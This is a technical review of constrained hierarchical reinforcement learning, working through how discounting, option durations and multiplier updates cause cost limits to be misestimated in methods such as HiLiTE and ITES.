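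A second gridworld had two goals, worth 1 and 2. The standard model's policies got worse as the grid grew, while those with γ_p = 1 and γ_d below 1 did equally well at every size. The score used a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸, so it barely penalised delay.

### From rewards to costs

The paper deals only with reward. The extension to cost is a further step, but a short one: the same equations hold with c_t in place of r_t. If the robot always takes Short, with γ_r = 0.95, γ_p = 1 and γ_d = 0.95, its cost estimate satisfies V = 0.857 + 0.95V, and so

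V = 0.857/0.05 = 17.1,

compared with 4.62 under per-step discounting.

This error is on the safe side when the limit applies to costs discounted per step. Every option lasts at least one step, so its true exit discount is at most γ, and replacing it with γ gives later costs at least their correct weight. If costs are never negative and the option costs are exact, a manager that keeps the per-decision total below d also keeps the per-step total below d.

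It may give up a lot of reward to do so. Under a per-step limit of 5, the robot could always take Short and earn 4.62. A manager that discounts per decision estimates its cost as 17.1p, where p is the probability of Short, so it limits p to 0.29. Its true discounted cost is then 0.74 and its reward is 2.06.

The safety margin also depends on using the same discount factor per time step and per decision. With a per-decision factor of 0.6, the calculated cost would be 0.857/0.4 = 2.14, less than half the true cost.

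If the limit applies to the undiscounted cost of an episode, the per-decision estimate can instead be too low. Over 1,000 steps, the robot makes 250 Short trips at a total cost of 250. Under a limit of 25, a manager with an estimate of 17.1 would judge always taking Short to be safe, although its cost is ten times the limit. Per-step discounting gives an even lower estimate of 4.62. An infinite-horizon estimate can also be too high if the episode is short. After 20 steps, the robot has made only five trips, at a cost of 5. For this policy, the total cost first exceeds the per-decision estimate at 72 steps, when the eighteenth trip ends.

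Per-decision totals also depend on how the designer divides behaviour into options. Suppose a cost of 1 follows a 20-step trip. It counts as 0.95 if the trip is one option, and as 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 if the trip is twenty primitive actions. A manager that can choose either could lower its estimated cost by choosing the primitive actions, even though the robot would move in the same way. *Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in a simulated choice between food and a drug. If every level uses the same discount factor and the abstraction removes time, consecutive states get the same value however close they are to the goal.

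### Random durations and the expected-length model

*Discovering Temporal Structure* points out that averaging over the duration turns the manager's problem into an ordinary MDP, which can be sufficient in practice. Averaging γ^τ gives the exact exit model, while dropping τ and applying γ once gives per-decision discounting. Discounting by the mean duration tends to give later costs too little weight, as with the earlier option of 2 or 20 steps.

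The error can be large. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an option lasts 1 step or 19 steps with equal probability. The correct exit discount is (0.900 + 0.135)/2 = 0.518, but using the mean duration of 10 steps gives 0.349, so the manager undercounts later costs by about a third. Using the mean duration never overestimates the exit discount, by Jensen's inequality, because γ^τ is a convex function of τ.

If the option has a cost of 1 on its first step and always returns to the same state, the true total is 1/(1 − 0.518) = 2.07, but the manager's estimate is 1/(1 − 0.349) = 1.54. With a limit of 1.8, the manager would approve a policy that exceeds the limit.

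The error depends heavily on γ. When the error is small, the correct exit discount exceeds the approximation by a fraction of about ½(ln γ)² times the variance of the duration. With the same two durations and γ = 0.99, the approximation makes one exit discount only 0.4% too low. Repeating the option magnifies this error, making the total about 4% too low.

If an option can end in several places, discounting by its mean duration can cause more serious errors. Suppose half the runs last one step and end in a pit, and the other half last 19 steps and end safely. The pit should have weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the exit model, but using the mean duration of 10 steps gives it 0.5 × 0.349 = 0.17. The manager therefore discounts the cost of falling in as if it came nine steps later. Costs that follow the slow, safe exit get too much weight, so the overall error could have either sign.

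Abel, Winder and colleagues deliberately use the mean duration in *The Expected-Length Model of Options*. The exact model requires the probability of ending in each state at each possible time. Even if the designer cuts the model off after 1/(1 − γ) steps, it has |S|²/(1 − γ) numbers to estimate per option, where |S| is the number of states. The expected-length model has about 2|S|², and the learner can estimate them from each run's start state, end state, total reward and duration.

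They prove that, with high probability, the two models give similar values in tasks that end at a goal, provided durations don't vary much. They describe the bound as quite loose. In a six-state example designed to show the difference, half the runs finished in two steps and the rest could get stuck along the way. The gap in value shrank as getting stuck became less likely, but only to about 0.15, where the maximum value was 1.

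On four simulated domains, with γ = 0.99 and 30 trials each, the expected-length model reached the same final performance as the exact model and often needed fewer samples. The exception was the smaller of two versions of Bridge Room, where the agent can cross a short bridge over pits or take longer, safe corridors around them. The difference there was not statistically significant, and the expected-length model was less consistent across trials. Sometimes the agent crossed safely several times early on and overestimated the bridge option's value until it had fallen often enough to correct the estimate.

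In Four Rooms, Abel and colleagues found that the two models assigned different values to states but led to identical policies. That is enough for maximising reward, because only the ranking of the options matters, but it is not enough for a cost limit, which requires the value itself to be right.

The model also simplifies discounting within an option by multiplying the undiscounted total reward by γ raised to the mean duration. Applied to cost, this gives 0.815 for Short instead of 0.857. It would still give 0.815 if the cost fell on the first step and should not be discounted. A designer could keep the exact option cost and use the approximation only for the exit model, or average γ^τ over the recorded runs. Averaging γ^τ separately for each end state takes little extra work because the learner already records each run's duration.

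### Different discounts for reward and cost

So far, reward and cost have used the same discounting scheme. Suppose instead that reward has a per-step factor γ_R and cost a per-step factor γ_C. At time t, the Lagrangian then contains

γ_R^t r_t − λγ_C^t c_t = γ_R^t [r_t − λ(γ_C/γ_R)^t c_t].

The multiplier λ is constant, but the effective weight on cost changes over time. It decays towards zero if cost has a smaller discount factor than reward, and grows without limit if cost has the larger one. Because the weight changes at each step, a manager may need to behave differently in the same state at different times.

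For example, suppose a robot chooses at every step between working, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and resting, which has neither. The discount factors are γ_R = 0.9 for reward and γ_C = 0.5 for cost, and the limit on discounted cost is 0.25. A stationary policy works with the same probability p at every step. Its discounted cost is 2p, so p is at most 0.125 and its discounted reward is at most 1.25. If the robot instead rests for three steps and then works forever, its discounted cost is 0.5³/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25 and its discounted reward is 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29. No policy within the limit does better, because the ratio of discounted reward to discounted cost is higher the later the robot works.

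Feinberg and Shwartz developed the theory of such problems in the 1990s. In *Mixed Criteria*, they explain that several discount factors arise naturally when, for instance, the price of computing falls at one rate and money loses value at another. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when the objective adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy close to the optimum, even with finitely many states and actions.

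For problems with cost limits, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step, the policy may vary with time and randomise, but randomising adds at most as many actions in total as there are constraints. The working robot has one constraint. If that constraint's limit rises to 0.3, the robot should work with probability 0.2 on the third step and always from the fourth.

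The policy eventually stops changing over time because the term with the discount factor closest to 1 comes to dominate. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, explain the argument for a single objective that sums several discounted rewards. After enough steps, the faster-decaying terms are too small to justify even a slightly suboptimal action for the slowest-decaying term. The robot's reward decays more slowly than its cost, so the robot eventually ignores cost altogether. A designer who gives cost a lower discount factor than reward may get this result.

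Adding the time to the state lets the manager account for the changing price. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives an algorithm for minimising one discounted cost under a limit on another. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* proves that finding the best stationary policy, which ignores time, is NP-hard for constrained problems with several discount factors.

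A hierarchical system can have this problem even with a single γ if it discounts reward per time step and cost per decision. After n options and t steps, the effective weight on cost relative to reward is λγ^n/γ^t. With γ = 0.95, ten Short trips multiply this weight by 4.7 and ten Long trips multiply it by about 100. The best manager may therefore need to track both the time and the number of decisions.

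A manager that restarts its discounting at each decision can do worse than any plan it would have chosen. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that adds up the value of play, discounted at 0.5, and of work, discounted at 0.9. Always working is worth 3.00, and playing once before working for ever is worth 3.20. The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but tomorrow it faces the same choice, so it plays for ever and gets 1.00. Pitis proves that, under a set of rationality axioms, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine objectives with different discount factors, and proposes adding one parameter per objective to the state as a remedy.

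The working robot would have the same problem. If it restarted its plan at every step, it would never work, because the plan would always be to rest for three more steps. With its two discount factors swapped and the limit set at 1.9, the best plan is to work for two steps and then rest permanently. A robot that restarted both the clock and the limit at every step would instead work forever, at a discounted cost of 10.

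### When average cost avoids the problem

If both reward and cost are long-run averages per time step, there are no discount factors to mismatch. Random durations are also easier to handle, because the manager's equation for average cost depends on each option's duration only through its mean.

Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) turn this equation into a learning algorithm in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*. The algorithm estimates the reward rate, the option values and each option's mean duration, and it divides every update by that mean so that long options do not destabilise learning. They warn against dividing by the duration of the latest run. For example, an option that costs 1 per run and lasts 1 or 19 steps with equal probability has a true cost rate of 1/10 = 0.1, but dividing each run's cost by its duration and averaging the results gives (1 + 1/19)/2 = 0.526.

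The original convergence proof assumed that every policy settles into a single recurring set of states. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes gaps in that proof and establishes convergence under a weaker condition, roughly that some policy can lead from any recurring state to any other. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, prove the first convergence rates for finite training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error of their option values falls as 1/k, where k is the number of iterations. Their proofs again assume a single recurring set, and also that option durations have finite variance. Their algorithms update every state-option pair at each iteration, which in practice requires a simulator.

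These results concern reward alone. For a fixed multiplier λ, they also apply to reward minus λ times cost, but they do not establish how to find λ or when to randomise.

Averages are also the wrong measure for many tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that if the agent stops for good once it reaches a goal, every policy has an average reward of zero and the manager has nothing to optimise. Limiting average cost while discounting reward reintroduces the mismatch in another form, and Feinberg and Shwartz note that an optimal policy may not exist when a problem mixes the two criteria. Suppose the working robot has discounted reward and an average cost limit of zero. It can work for any finite number of steps and then rest for ever without exceeding the limit. Working one step longer always earns more reward, so there is no best time to stop.

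## HiLiTE and enforcing the constraint only at the manager

Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, limit the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, so their cost formulas contain no discount factors. Their method, HiLiTE (Hierarchically Limited consTraint Enforcement), enforces the limit only at the manager. The worker receives a subgoal, such as a doorway, and a fixed penalty for any cost it incurs on the way there, but it has no limit of its own. They designed the method for tasks with long episodes or rare rewards, where single-level constrained learners tend to break the limit or never find the goal.

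### Why the worker gets no limit

Pankayaraj and Varakantham give three reasons against the more obvious design, in which the manager issues a cost limit along with each subgoal. Cost is usually a continuous number, so the manager would have infinitely many pairs of subgoal and limit to choose from. Workers usually earn reward for being close to the subgoal, and a worker with a limit may stop short to stay within it. It is also hard to divide the overall limit among options without being too strict or too lenient.

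The first reason is weak for HiLiTE's own tasks, where every cost is a multiple of 10. A limit of 30 has only four possible levels (0, 10, 20 and 30), so with seven subgoals the manager would have 28 choices. The second reason concerns the worker's reward more than its limit, and HiLiTE changes that reward anyway. The third reason is serious because the right share of the limit for one option depends on how much the later options will need. Later methods that divide a limit into budgets have to solve that problem first.

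### Counting the cost so far

The manager's constraint adapts a single-level method from Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*. An ordinary cost critic estimates the cost-to-go V_C(s). A backward value function B(s) estimates the cost that the agent has already accrued on reaching s, including the cost in s itself. It satisfies

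B(s') = c(s') + E[B(s)],

where the expectation is over the states s that tend to come just before s'. The agent does not have to run time in reverse to learn B. It can record the cost so far whenever it reaches a state and average the records.

Adding the two estimates counts the current state twice, so the flat constraint is

B(s) + V_C(s) − c(s) ≤ d for every state s.

The left side is the expected total cost of a run that passes through s. This turns a limit on whole runs into a condition the agent can check in any state.

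B averages the cost so far over runs, so it doesn't track the cost of the current run. Suppose half the runs that reach a doorway have cost 0 so far and half have cost 30, and the rest of the route costs 10. B is 15 at the doorway, and adding the remaining 10 gives 25, which is within a limit of 30, so the agent carries on in both cases. Half the runs end with a total cost of 10 and half with 40. This is consistent with a limit on expected cost, but the agent can't become more careful after a high-cost start unless the state records the cost so far.

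HiLiTE applies the same idea to the manager's choices:

E[B(s) + V_C(s) − C(s)] ≤ d.

Here C(s) is the expected cost of the option that the manager starts in s, and B and V_C both include it. The expectation is over the states in which the manager makes a choice. For example, suppose runs that reach a doorway have cost 10 so far, the next option costs 10 and everything after it costs 5. Then B is 20, V_C is 15, and the sum is 20 + 15 − 10 = 25.

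To justify learning B from ordinary runs, Pankayaraj and Varakantham argue that both levels settle into a unique long-run distribution over states. They assume that every option ends after finitely many steps and that the distribution of the worker's start states stays the same throughout training. The argument replaces the manager's transition probabilities with the worker's long-run distribution, which looks wrong as written because that distribution covers every state the worker passes through. If an option crosses four cells and always ends in a fifth, the manager reaches the fifth cell with probability 1, but the worker spends only 20% of its time there. Averages of recorded runs don't depend on this substitution, so the problem affects the proof more than the learning rule.

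### When duration depends on where the option ends

The paper also assumes that an option's duration and its end state are independent, given the start state and the choice:

p(s', τ | s, o) = p(s' | s, o) p(τ | s, o).

A blocked route breaks this assumption. Suppose a robot crosses a yard. With probability 0.8 the way is clear, and it reaches the north door in 5 steps at no cost. With probability 0.2 it meets an obstacle, takes 15 steps, incurs a cost of 10 and ends at the south door. Let the cost-to-go be 5 from the north door and 20 from the south door. The expected total is

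0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.

This sum does not include duration, so the assumption is harmless when the limit is on undiscounted cost and the episode runs until the task is done.

A time limit changes that. Suppose episodes stop after 20 steps, and the robot now incurs a cost of 1 for every step left when it reaches the north door and no cost at the south door. It always reaches the north door with 15 steps left, so the expected total cost is 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14. The independent model mixes the slow runs into the north door's arrival times, so it predicts an average of 13 steps left and a total cost of 12.4. With a cost limit of 13, a manager planning with this model would approve a policy that breaks the limit. Discounting causes a similar error, because the model attaches the wrong delays to later costs. A manager that learns V_C directly from recorded runs avoids both errors, since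 each record keeps the duration and the end state together.

To reduce noise, HiLiTE can replace each option's recorded cost with its expected cost, but this loses the link between cost and end state. In the original yard example, it assigns the crossing a cost of 2 whichever door the robot reaches. The expected total becomes 22 instead of 30 for runs through the south door, and 7 instead of 5 for runs through the north door. These errors cancel in the average, which is still 10, but if each state were checked separately against a limit of 25, the south door would wrongly pass.

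### An average in place of a limit at every state

Satija and colleagues require the flat constraint to hold in every state, including the start. No cost has accrued before the start, so B(s₀) = c(s₀) and the condition reduces to the original limit, V_C(s₀) ≤ d. HiLiTE's formula requires only the average over the manager's decision states to stay within d, so it can be satisfied even when one of those states exceeds the limit.

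Suppose half the runs take a shortcut, a single option that reaches the goal at a cost of 50. The other half take nine options with a total cost of 10. The true expected cost is 30. The sum in HiLiTE's formula is 30 at the start and 10 at each of the eight later states on the long route. Each run visits the start once and makes four later decisions on average, so the average is

(1 × 30 + 4 × 10)/5 = 14.

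The average would satisfy a limit of 20, although the true cost is 30. This is because the average gives more weight to runs with many decisions, which here are the low-cost runs.

Satija and colleagues state in a proposition that such an average is never below the true expected cost, and that the two are equal if every run has the same number of decisions. The shortcut example shows that the inequality does not always hold in HiLiTE's setting, where runs can reach the goal after different numbers of options. If an implementation of HiLiTE checks the sum at each state, as the flat method does, it also checks the start state, which removes the problem. Some local rule is necessary in any case, because the formula alone does not determine which subgoals the manager may choose in a particular state.

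Checking every state can rule out a policy that meets the limit on average. With a limit of 12, the yard crossing is acceptable on average, but runs through the south door have an expected total of 30. If getting home from there costs at least 20, no choice at that door satisfies the constraint. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is generally stricter than the original limit and may lead to a suboptimal policy. When their agent's policy becomes infeasible, the agent switches to updates that only reduce cost. On one simulated task, some of their runs never recovered.

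Pankayaraj and Varakantham also take their safety guarantee during training from the flat paper, whose theorem says that if the current policy meets the limit, so does the next one, provided the update is small enough. The total variation distance between the two policies in each state may be at most

(d − V_C(s₀)) / (2 c_max T²),

where c_max is the largest cost per step and T is the episode length. The proof of this version uses only the size of the update, not the constraints on individual states. For the grid task in the flat paper, c_max is 10, T is 200 and d is 20. If the current policy has an expected cost of 10, the permitted change is 10/800,000, so each update may move about one part in 80,000 of the policy's probability. Practical training takes much larger steps.

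In a hierarchy, small manager updates are not enough even in theory, because the theorem assumes a fixed environment and the manager's environment changes while the worker is still learning.

The flat experiments also compare discounted estimates with an undiscounted limit, since they use γ = 0.99 for the value functions. By step 100, a pit that cost 10 on step 1 contributes only 10 × 0.99⁹⁹ = 3.7 to the backward estimate, which makes the check too lenient.

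### The worker's fixed price

HiLiTE gives the worker a positive reward for reaching its subgoal and zero otherwise, which removes the incentive to hover nearby. The worker then maximises

Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a),

where Q is the expected future reward for reaching the subgoal and Q_C is the expected future cost. This resembles the Lagrangian, but nothing in the worker's objective ties λ to the overall limit d.

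For example, a worker might have two routes to a door. The short one takes 5 steps and crosses a pit on the third, which incurs a cost of 10. The long one takes 15 steps and incurs no cost. If the reward at the door is 1 and the worker's discount factor is 0.95, the short route is worth 0.815 − 9.025λ and the long one 0.488. The worker therefore takes the short route whenever λ is below 0.036.

Now suppose the task has three such doors in a row and the limit is 20. If λ is below 0.036, the total cost is 30, which exceeds the limit. Above that value the cost drops to 0, but the robot needs 45 steps. The fastest plan within the limit crosses two pits and goes round the third, in 25 steps. The manager cannot select this plan, because its subgoals are the same doors whichever route the worker takes. A subgoal on the detour would solve this, so how well the manager can use its limit depends on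 where the designer puts the subgoals.

The second of the three objections to passing limits down applies again when λ is large. If the long route is closed and λ exceeds 0.09, the worker's best value for reaching the door is below zero, so it does better by never arriving.

### Experiments in grids and puddles

Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with the flat backward-value method, a flat Lyapunov method (which also converts the overall limit into local constraints) and a hierarchical learner with no constraint. In all three environments, each step on a hazard incurs a cost of 10.

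In Four Rooms, the reward for reaching the goal is 1,000. Pits lie along the short path, and the limit of 30 allows three of them, so the agent has to find a long way round. In the Grid task, the reward for reaching the goal is 5,000 with a key and 1,000 without it. The Grid experiments use limits of 60 and 90, with either 3 or 7 subgoals. Puddle has a continuous state space, and the reward at the goal is again 1,000. Its limit is 20 in the text and the figure's caption but 30 in the panel label.

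| Task and limit | HiLiTE | Flat backward-value | Flat Lyapunov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, 30 | Within the limit, same reward as unconstrained hierarchy | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Grid, 60 and 90 | Well within the limit, reward close to unconstrained hierarchy | Within the limit, much lower reward | Within the limit, much lower reward |
| Puddle, 20 or 30 | Cost below 20, higher reward | Fails to reach the goal | Breaks the limit early, later fails to reach the goal |

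The unconstrained hierarchical learner also exceeded the limit in Four Rooms. In Grid, the number of subgoals made little difference to HiLiTE. In Puddle, HiLiTE's cost was below 20, which satisfies either limit, so the discrepancy does not change its result. It does leave unclear how strict the test was for the other methods.

These results are good evidence that hierarchy helps on such tasks. The flat backward-value method had performed better on the original grid, which had no key. Satija and colleagues found that it kept to a limit of 20 more closely than the Lyapunov method did on that grid, but earned somewhat less reward.

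The main comparisons are weaker evidence for putting the limit at the manager. The flat methods had no subgoals to guide exploration, and the unconstrained hierarchy had no penalty on the worker. A run with the worker's penalty but without the manager's constraint would separate the two effects, but the main comparisons do not include one. Since HiLiTE's costs in Grid were well below the limits, the penalty may have accounted for much of the reduction in cost.

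### Constraining the worker instead

Felippe Schmoeller da Roza and colleagues instead enforced constraints below the manager. *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) added a safety layer that modifies the low-level policy. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) separated planning from control and optimised the constraint at the lower level. In simulation, the 2023 system kept its performance while respecting the constraints, including in scenarios where a flat policy's performance deteriorated. The comparison is with a flat policy, so, like HiLiTE's, it does not show which level is the better place for the constraint.

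A worker chooses every primitive action, so it can change course when a hazard appears halfway through an option, while HiLiTE's manager has to wait until the option ends. But the manager's cost estimate covers the whole run. If earlier options have used 20 of a limit of 30, B includes that cost, and V_C includes the expected cost of a hazardous stretch ahead. A worker whose cost estimate stops at its subgoal has neither piece of information, so it may avoid a pit that the limit would easily allow, or enter one that puts the total over the limit.

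The horizon of the cost estimate therefore matters as much as the level at which the limit is imposed. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) splits a constrained problem with options into a high-level and a low-level CMDP and proves that the two have equal cost values. It imposes the full limit d on the low-level problem but sums the cost over the entire schedule, not just the current option, so the low-level policy can take later costs into account.

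*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* tests more directly where the constraint should be enforced. Its method, ITES, has safety terms at both levels, and the experiment removes them one level at a time. In the task, a simulated four-legged robot moves through a C-shaped maze and incurs a cost for being close to walls. The manager's safety terms reduced cost substantially, and adding the worker's reduced it further and made it less variable. With safety terms only at the manager, the robot could still break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal. HiLiTE's worker is always penalized to some degree for cost, so the experiment is not quite a test of HiLiTE, but it supports keeping that penalty.

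The same paper compares ITES with the 2022 safety-layer method on a simulated car. The safety layer needs a differentiable cost function, so it could not train on the original cost, which only records whether the car is in danger. With a smoother cost based on speed and distance to the walls, the safety layer was safer than ITES on the benchmark's measure (−480 against −228.7, where lower is safer) but earned far less reward (216 against 750). The smoother cost also gave the safety layer information about the walls that ITES did not use.

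*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) takes a set of options as given and leaves their low-level controllers unchanged. It learns the probability that each option will run safely and uses it to filter the manager's choices. This suits systems whose workers cannot be retrained. However, the filter does not by itself keep the total cost of a run below d, because it uses the probability of safe execution rather than expected cost. For example, ten options that are each 95% likely to run safely have only about a 60% chance of all doing so if their failures are independent.

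## ITES and a multiplier on the manager's cost estimate

A manager can use a Lagrange multiplier to penalize options for their predicted cost instead of ruling them out. ITES, introduced by Gregory Gorbov, Artem Latyshev and Aleksandr Panov in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, takes this approach. It limits the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, but its multiplier responds to a discounted estimate of the cost still to come, which can be less than half as large. Even so, ITES's average cost ended up below the limit on every task that had one.

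### A manager, a worker and two learned models

ITES builds on an earlier hierarchical method, HRAC, whose manager sets a new subgoal every k steps whether or not the worker has reached the last one. HRAC also penalises the manager for choosing subgoals more than about k steps away. In ITES, k is 20 for the maze and pushing tasks and 10 for Safety Gym, a navigation benchmark. Every option lasts exactly k steps, so the problems with random durations do not arise. At k = 20, a discount of 0.99 per decision is equivalent to 0.9995 per step.

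ITES adds two learned models. The cost model estimates the probability that a nearby position is safe, and the world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both start by training on 30,000 random steps.

The manager minimises

−Q + β_adj L_adj − β_safe p_safe + λQ_c,

where Q is the expected discounted reward, L_adj is the penalty for distant subgoals and p_safe is the cost model's probability that the subgoal is safe. The two β weights are fixed. Q_c is the manager's cost critic. It adds up the costs of the k steps in an interval without discounting them, and then discounts once per interval:

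Q_c(now) = E[cost of this interval + γ Q_c(next decision)].

The multiplier update is

λ ← [λ + Q_c − d]₊,

where the subscript means that a negative result becomes zero.

The worker has no multiplier. Its reward increases as it gets closer to the subgoal, and it has a separate safety term. To compute this term, ITES picks a random number n between 1 and k − 1 and uses the world model to simulate n steps of the worker's behaviour. It then applies the cost model to the final simulated state. Averaging over n gives the average safety of the simulated path. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the cost of every simulated state, but training was less stable and the results were less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and the build-up of prediction errors over long rollouts.

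### A discounted estimate and an undiscounted limit

Suppose an episode has 50 intervals and each costs 1. The true total is 50. With a discount of 0.99 per decision, an accurate critic's estimate at the start is

(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) = 39.5.

With 0.95, the estimate is 18.5. If the limit is 25, the first estimate still exceeds it, though by less than the true cost does. The second is below the limit, so the multiplier falls even though the true cost is twice the limit.

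The hyperparameter tables in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* give a discount of 0.99 for the manager and 0.95 for the worker. They list no separate value for the cost critic, but the manager's cost critic trains the same way as its reward critic, so 0.99 very probably applies to both. The milder of the two errors is therefore the relevant one.

The size of the underestimate depends on the number of decisions in an episode. Maze episodes have 500 steps and so 25 decisions. If cost is spread evenly, the estimate at the start is 89% of the true total. The pushing task has only five decisions, and its estimate is 98% of the total. Safety Gym episodes usually last 1,000 steps, which at k = 10 means 100 decisions, and the estimate falls to 63%. Costs that come late in the episode count for even less.

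The conversion factor that Li and colleagues apply to their limit would correct for this when costs are evenly spread. With 50 decisions and a discount of 0.99, it lowers the limit from 25 to 19.7, so the estimate of 39.5 is again twice the limit. They caution that discounted estimates alone cannot show that a policy meets an undiscounted limit.

### Cost-to-go leaves out past spending

A second error would remain even without discounting. Q_c estimates the remaining cost from the current decision to the end of the episode, so it equals the episode's total cost only at the start. After 30 of the 50 intervals, the remaining cost is 20, which is below the limit of 25, but the robot has already incurred a cost of 30.

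The update formula does not specify the states at which to evaluate Q_c. The manager learns with TD3, which trains on random batches of stored experience, so the natural choice is to average Q_c over each batch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) describes earlier work that set its multiplier this way. If a batch samples the 50 decisions uniformly, the undiscounted costs-to-go are 50, 49 and so on down to 1, and their average is 25.5, so a policy that costs twice the limit appears to exceed it only slightly.

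Discounting lowers the average further:

| Discount per decision | Estimate at the start | Average over all 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25.5 |
| 0.99 | 39.5 | 21.8 |
| 0.95 | 18.5 | 13.0 |

So the limit of 25 can look satisfied even at a discount of 0.99. With an estimate of 21.8, each update lowers λ by 3.2 until λ reaches zero, whereas an update based on the true total would raise λ by 25.

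For the paper's tasks, we can calculate how high the true cost could go before λ started to rise. The figures below assume evenly spread costs, an accurate critic and a discount factor of 0.99.

| Task | Limit | Decisions per episode | True cost at which λ starts to rise, using start states | Using all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 25 | 28.1 | 52 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 25 | 225 | 416 |
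| SafePusher | 25 | 5 | 25.5 | 42 |
| Safety Gym | 40 | 100 | 63 | 107 |

On every task, the choice of states can add more to the error than discounting does.

Gorbov and colleagues write the constraint as Q_c(s, s_g, g) ≤ d, where s_g is the subgoal and g the final goal. This could be read as a separate condition at every state, although if Q_c were undiscounted, the condition at the start state would be enough to keep the expected total within d. One shared multiplier cannot enforce a separate condition at each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a uniform penalty tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions while leaving it unsafe in hazardous ones. One remedy, implemented in *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), is to train a network that outputs a different multiplier for each state. The conditions in *SafeRL-Kit*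 apply to initial states, where there is no earlier cost to leave out.

The analysis above assumes that the critic stops counting cost at the end of the episode, as the definition of Q_c in ITES implies. Some implementations, including the cost critic of Li and colleagues, keep adding predicted cost beyond the time limit, as if the episode had been interrupted. This can change the direction of the error. With a cost of 1 per interval and a discount of 0.99, such a critic would give 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every decision, twice the true total of 50. In an episode with 100 decisions it would give exactly the true total, because the two errors and the extra cost cancel. In the mazes it would give four times the true total, and the multiplier would be far too strict.

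### Results against the limits

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES on two long-horizon benchmarks of their own and on Safety Gym. SafeAntMaze, the four-legged robot's maze task described earlier, has a C-shaped and a W-shaped version. Each step spent too close to a wall has a cost of 1. In SafePusher, a robot arm with seven joints pushes an object to a target, with a cost of 1 for each step the object is in a hazardous area. In the Safety Gym tasks, a simple robot or a car has to get past hazard zones to a goal, and one version gives a reward only for reaching the goal.

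They trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated it using the average undiscounted cost over 40 episodes, which is in the same units as the limit. The table compares ITES with whichever non-hierarchical method had the highest success rate or reward on each task. TD3LAG is TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier, TD3L/R adds a curriculum of intermediate subgoals to TD3LAG, and FOCOPS is a constrained policy optimisation method.

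| Task and limit | ITES: success or reward | ITES: cost | Best flat method: success or reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze, 25 | 0.88 | 15.2 | 0.38 (TD3L/R) | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze, 200 | 0.35 | 183 | 0.05 (TD3L/R) | 154 |
| SafePusher, 25 | 0.42 | 12.8 | 0.05 (TD3LAG) | 54.7 |
| PointGoal1, 40 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 15.75 (TD3LAG) | 56.2 |
| CarGoal1, 40 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 15.2 (FOCOPS) | 31.7 |
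| PointGoal1 with sparse reward, 40 | 8.64 | 33.5 | 7.64 (FOCOPS) | 22.9 |

Two flat methods had lower costs than ITES in the C-shaped maze but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents mostly stayed in place. The limit of 200 in the W-shaped maze was not very demanding, since five of the six flat methods also met it.

The preprint's abstract describes ITES as consistently meeting the limit across seeds, which is hard to reconcile with its cost of 15.2 ± 17.3 in the C-shaped maze. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 have a sample standard deviation of at most √(15.2 × 9.8 × 5/4) = 13.6. If 17.3 is instead the spread across episodes, some episodes exceeded the limit, which a constraint on expected cost allows. The abstract of the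 journal version of *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* claims only that mean episode costs stayed below the limits, and the results support that.

### What kept the costs down

The multiplier probably had little to do with the final costs. If the measured cost stays below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero. In the C-shaped maze, a true cost of 15.2 corresponds to an estimate of about 13.5 at the start state, or 7.3 averaged over all decisions. The update rule as written would then lower λ by at least 11 each time, so λ would soon be zero. In the W-shaped maze, λ would not rise until the true cost passed 225, and no method in the comparison had a final cost that high. The multiplier may still have mattered early in training, when costs were probably higher.

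The safety terms with fixed weights are a likelier explanation, at least in the mazes and SafePusher, where β_safe is 800. Swapping a certainly unsafe subgoal for a certainly safe one therefore lowers the manager's loss by 800. At λ = 1, the cost critic would have to predict a difference of 800 in cost to have the same effect, but a maze episode cannot cost more than 500. The worker's safety term has a weight of 6. Both weights are the same in the maze with a limit of 25 and the maze with a limit of 200, so how strongly the manager and worker avoid hazards does not depend on d.

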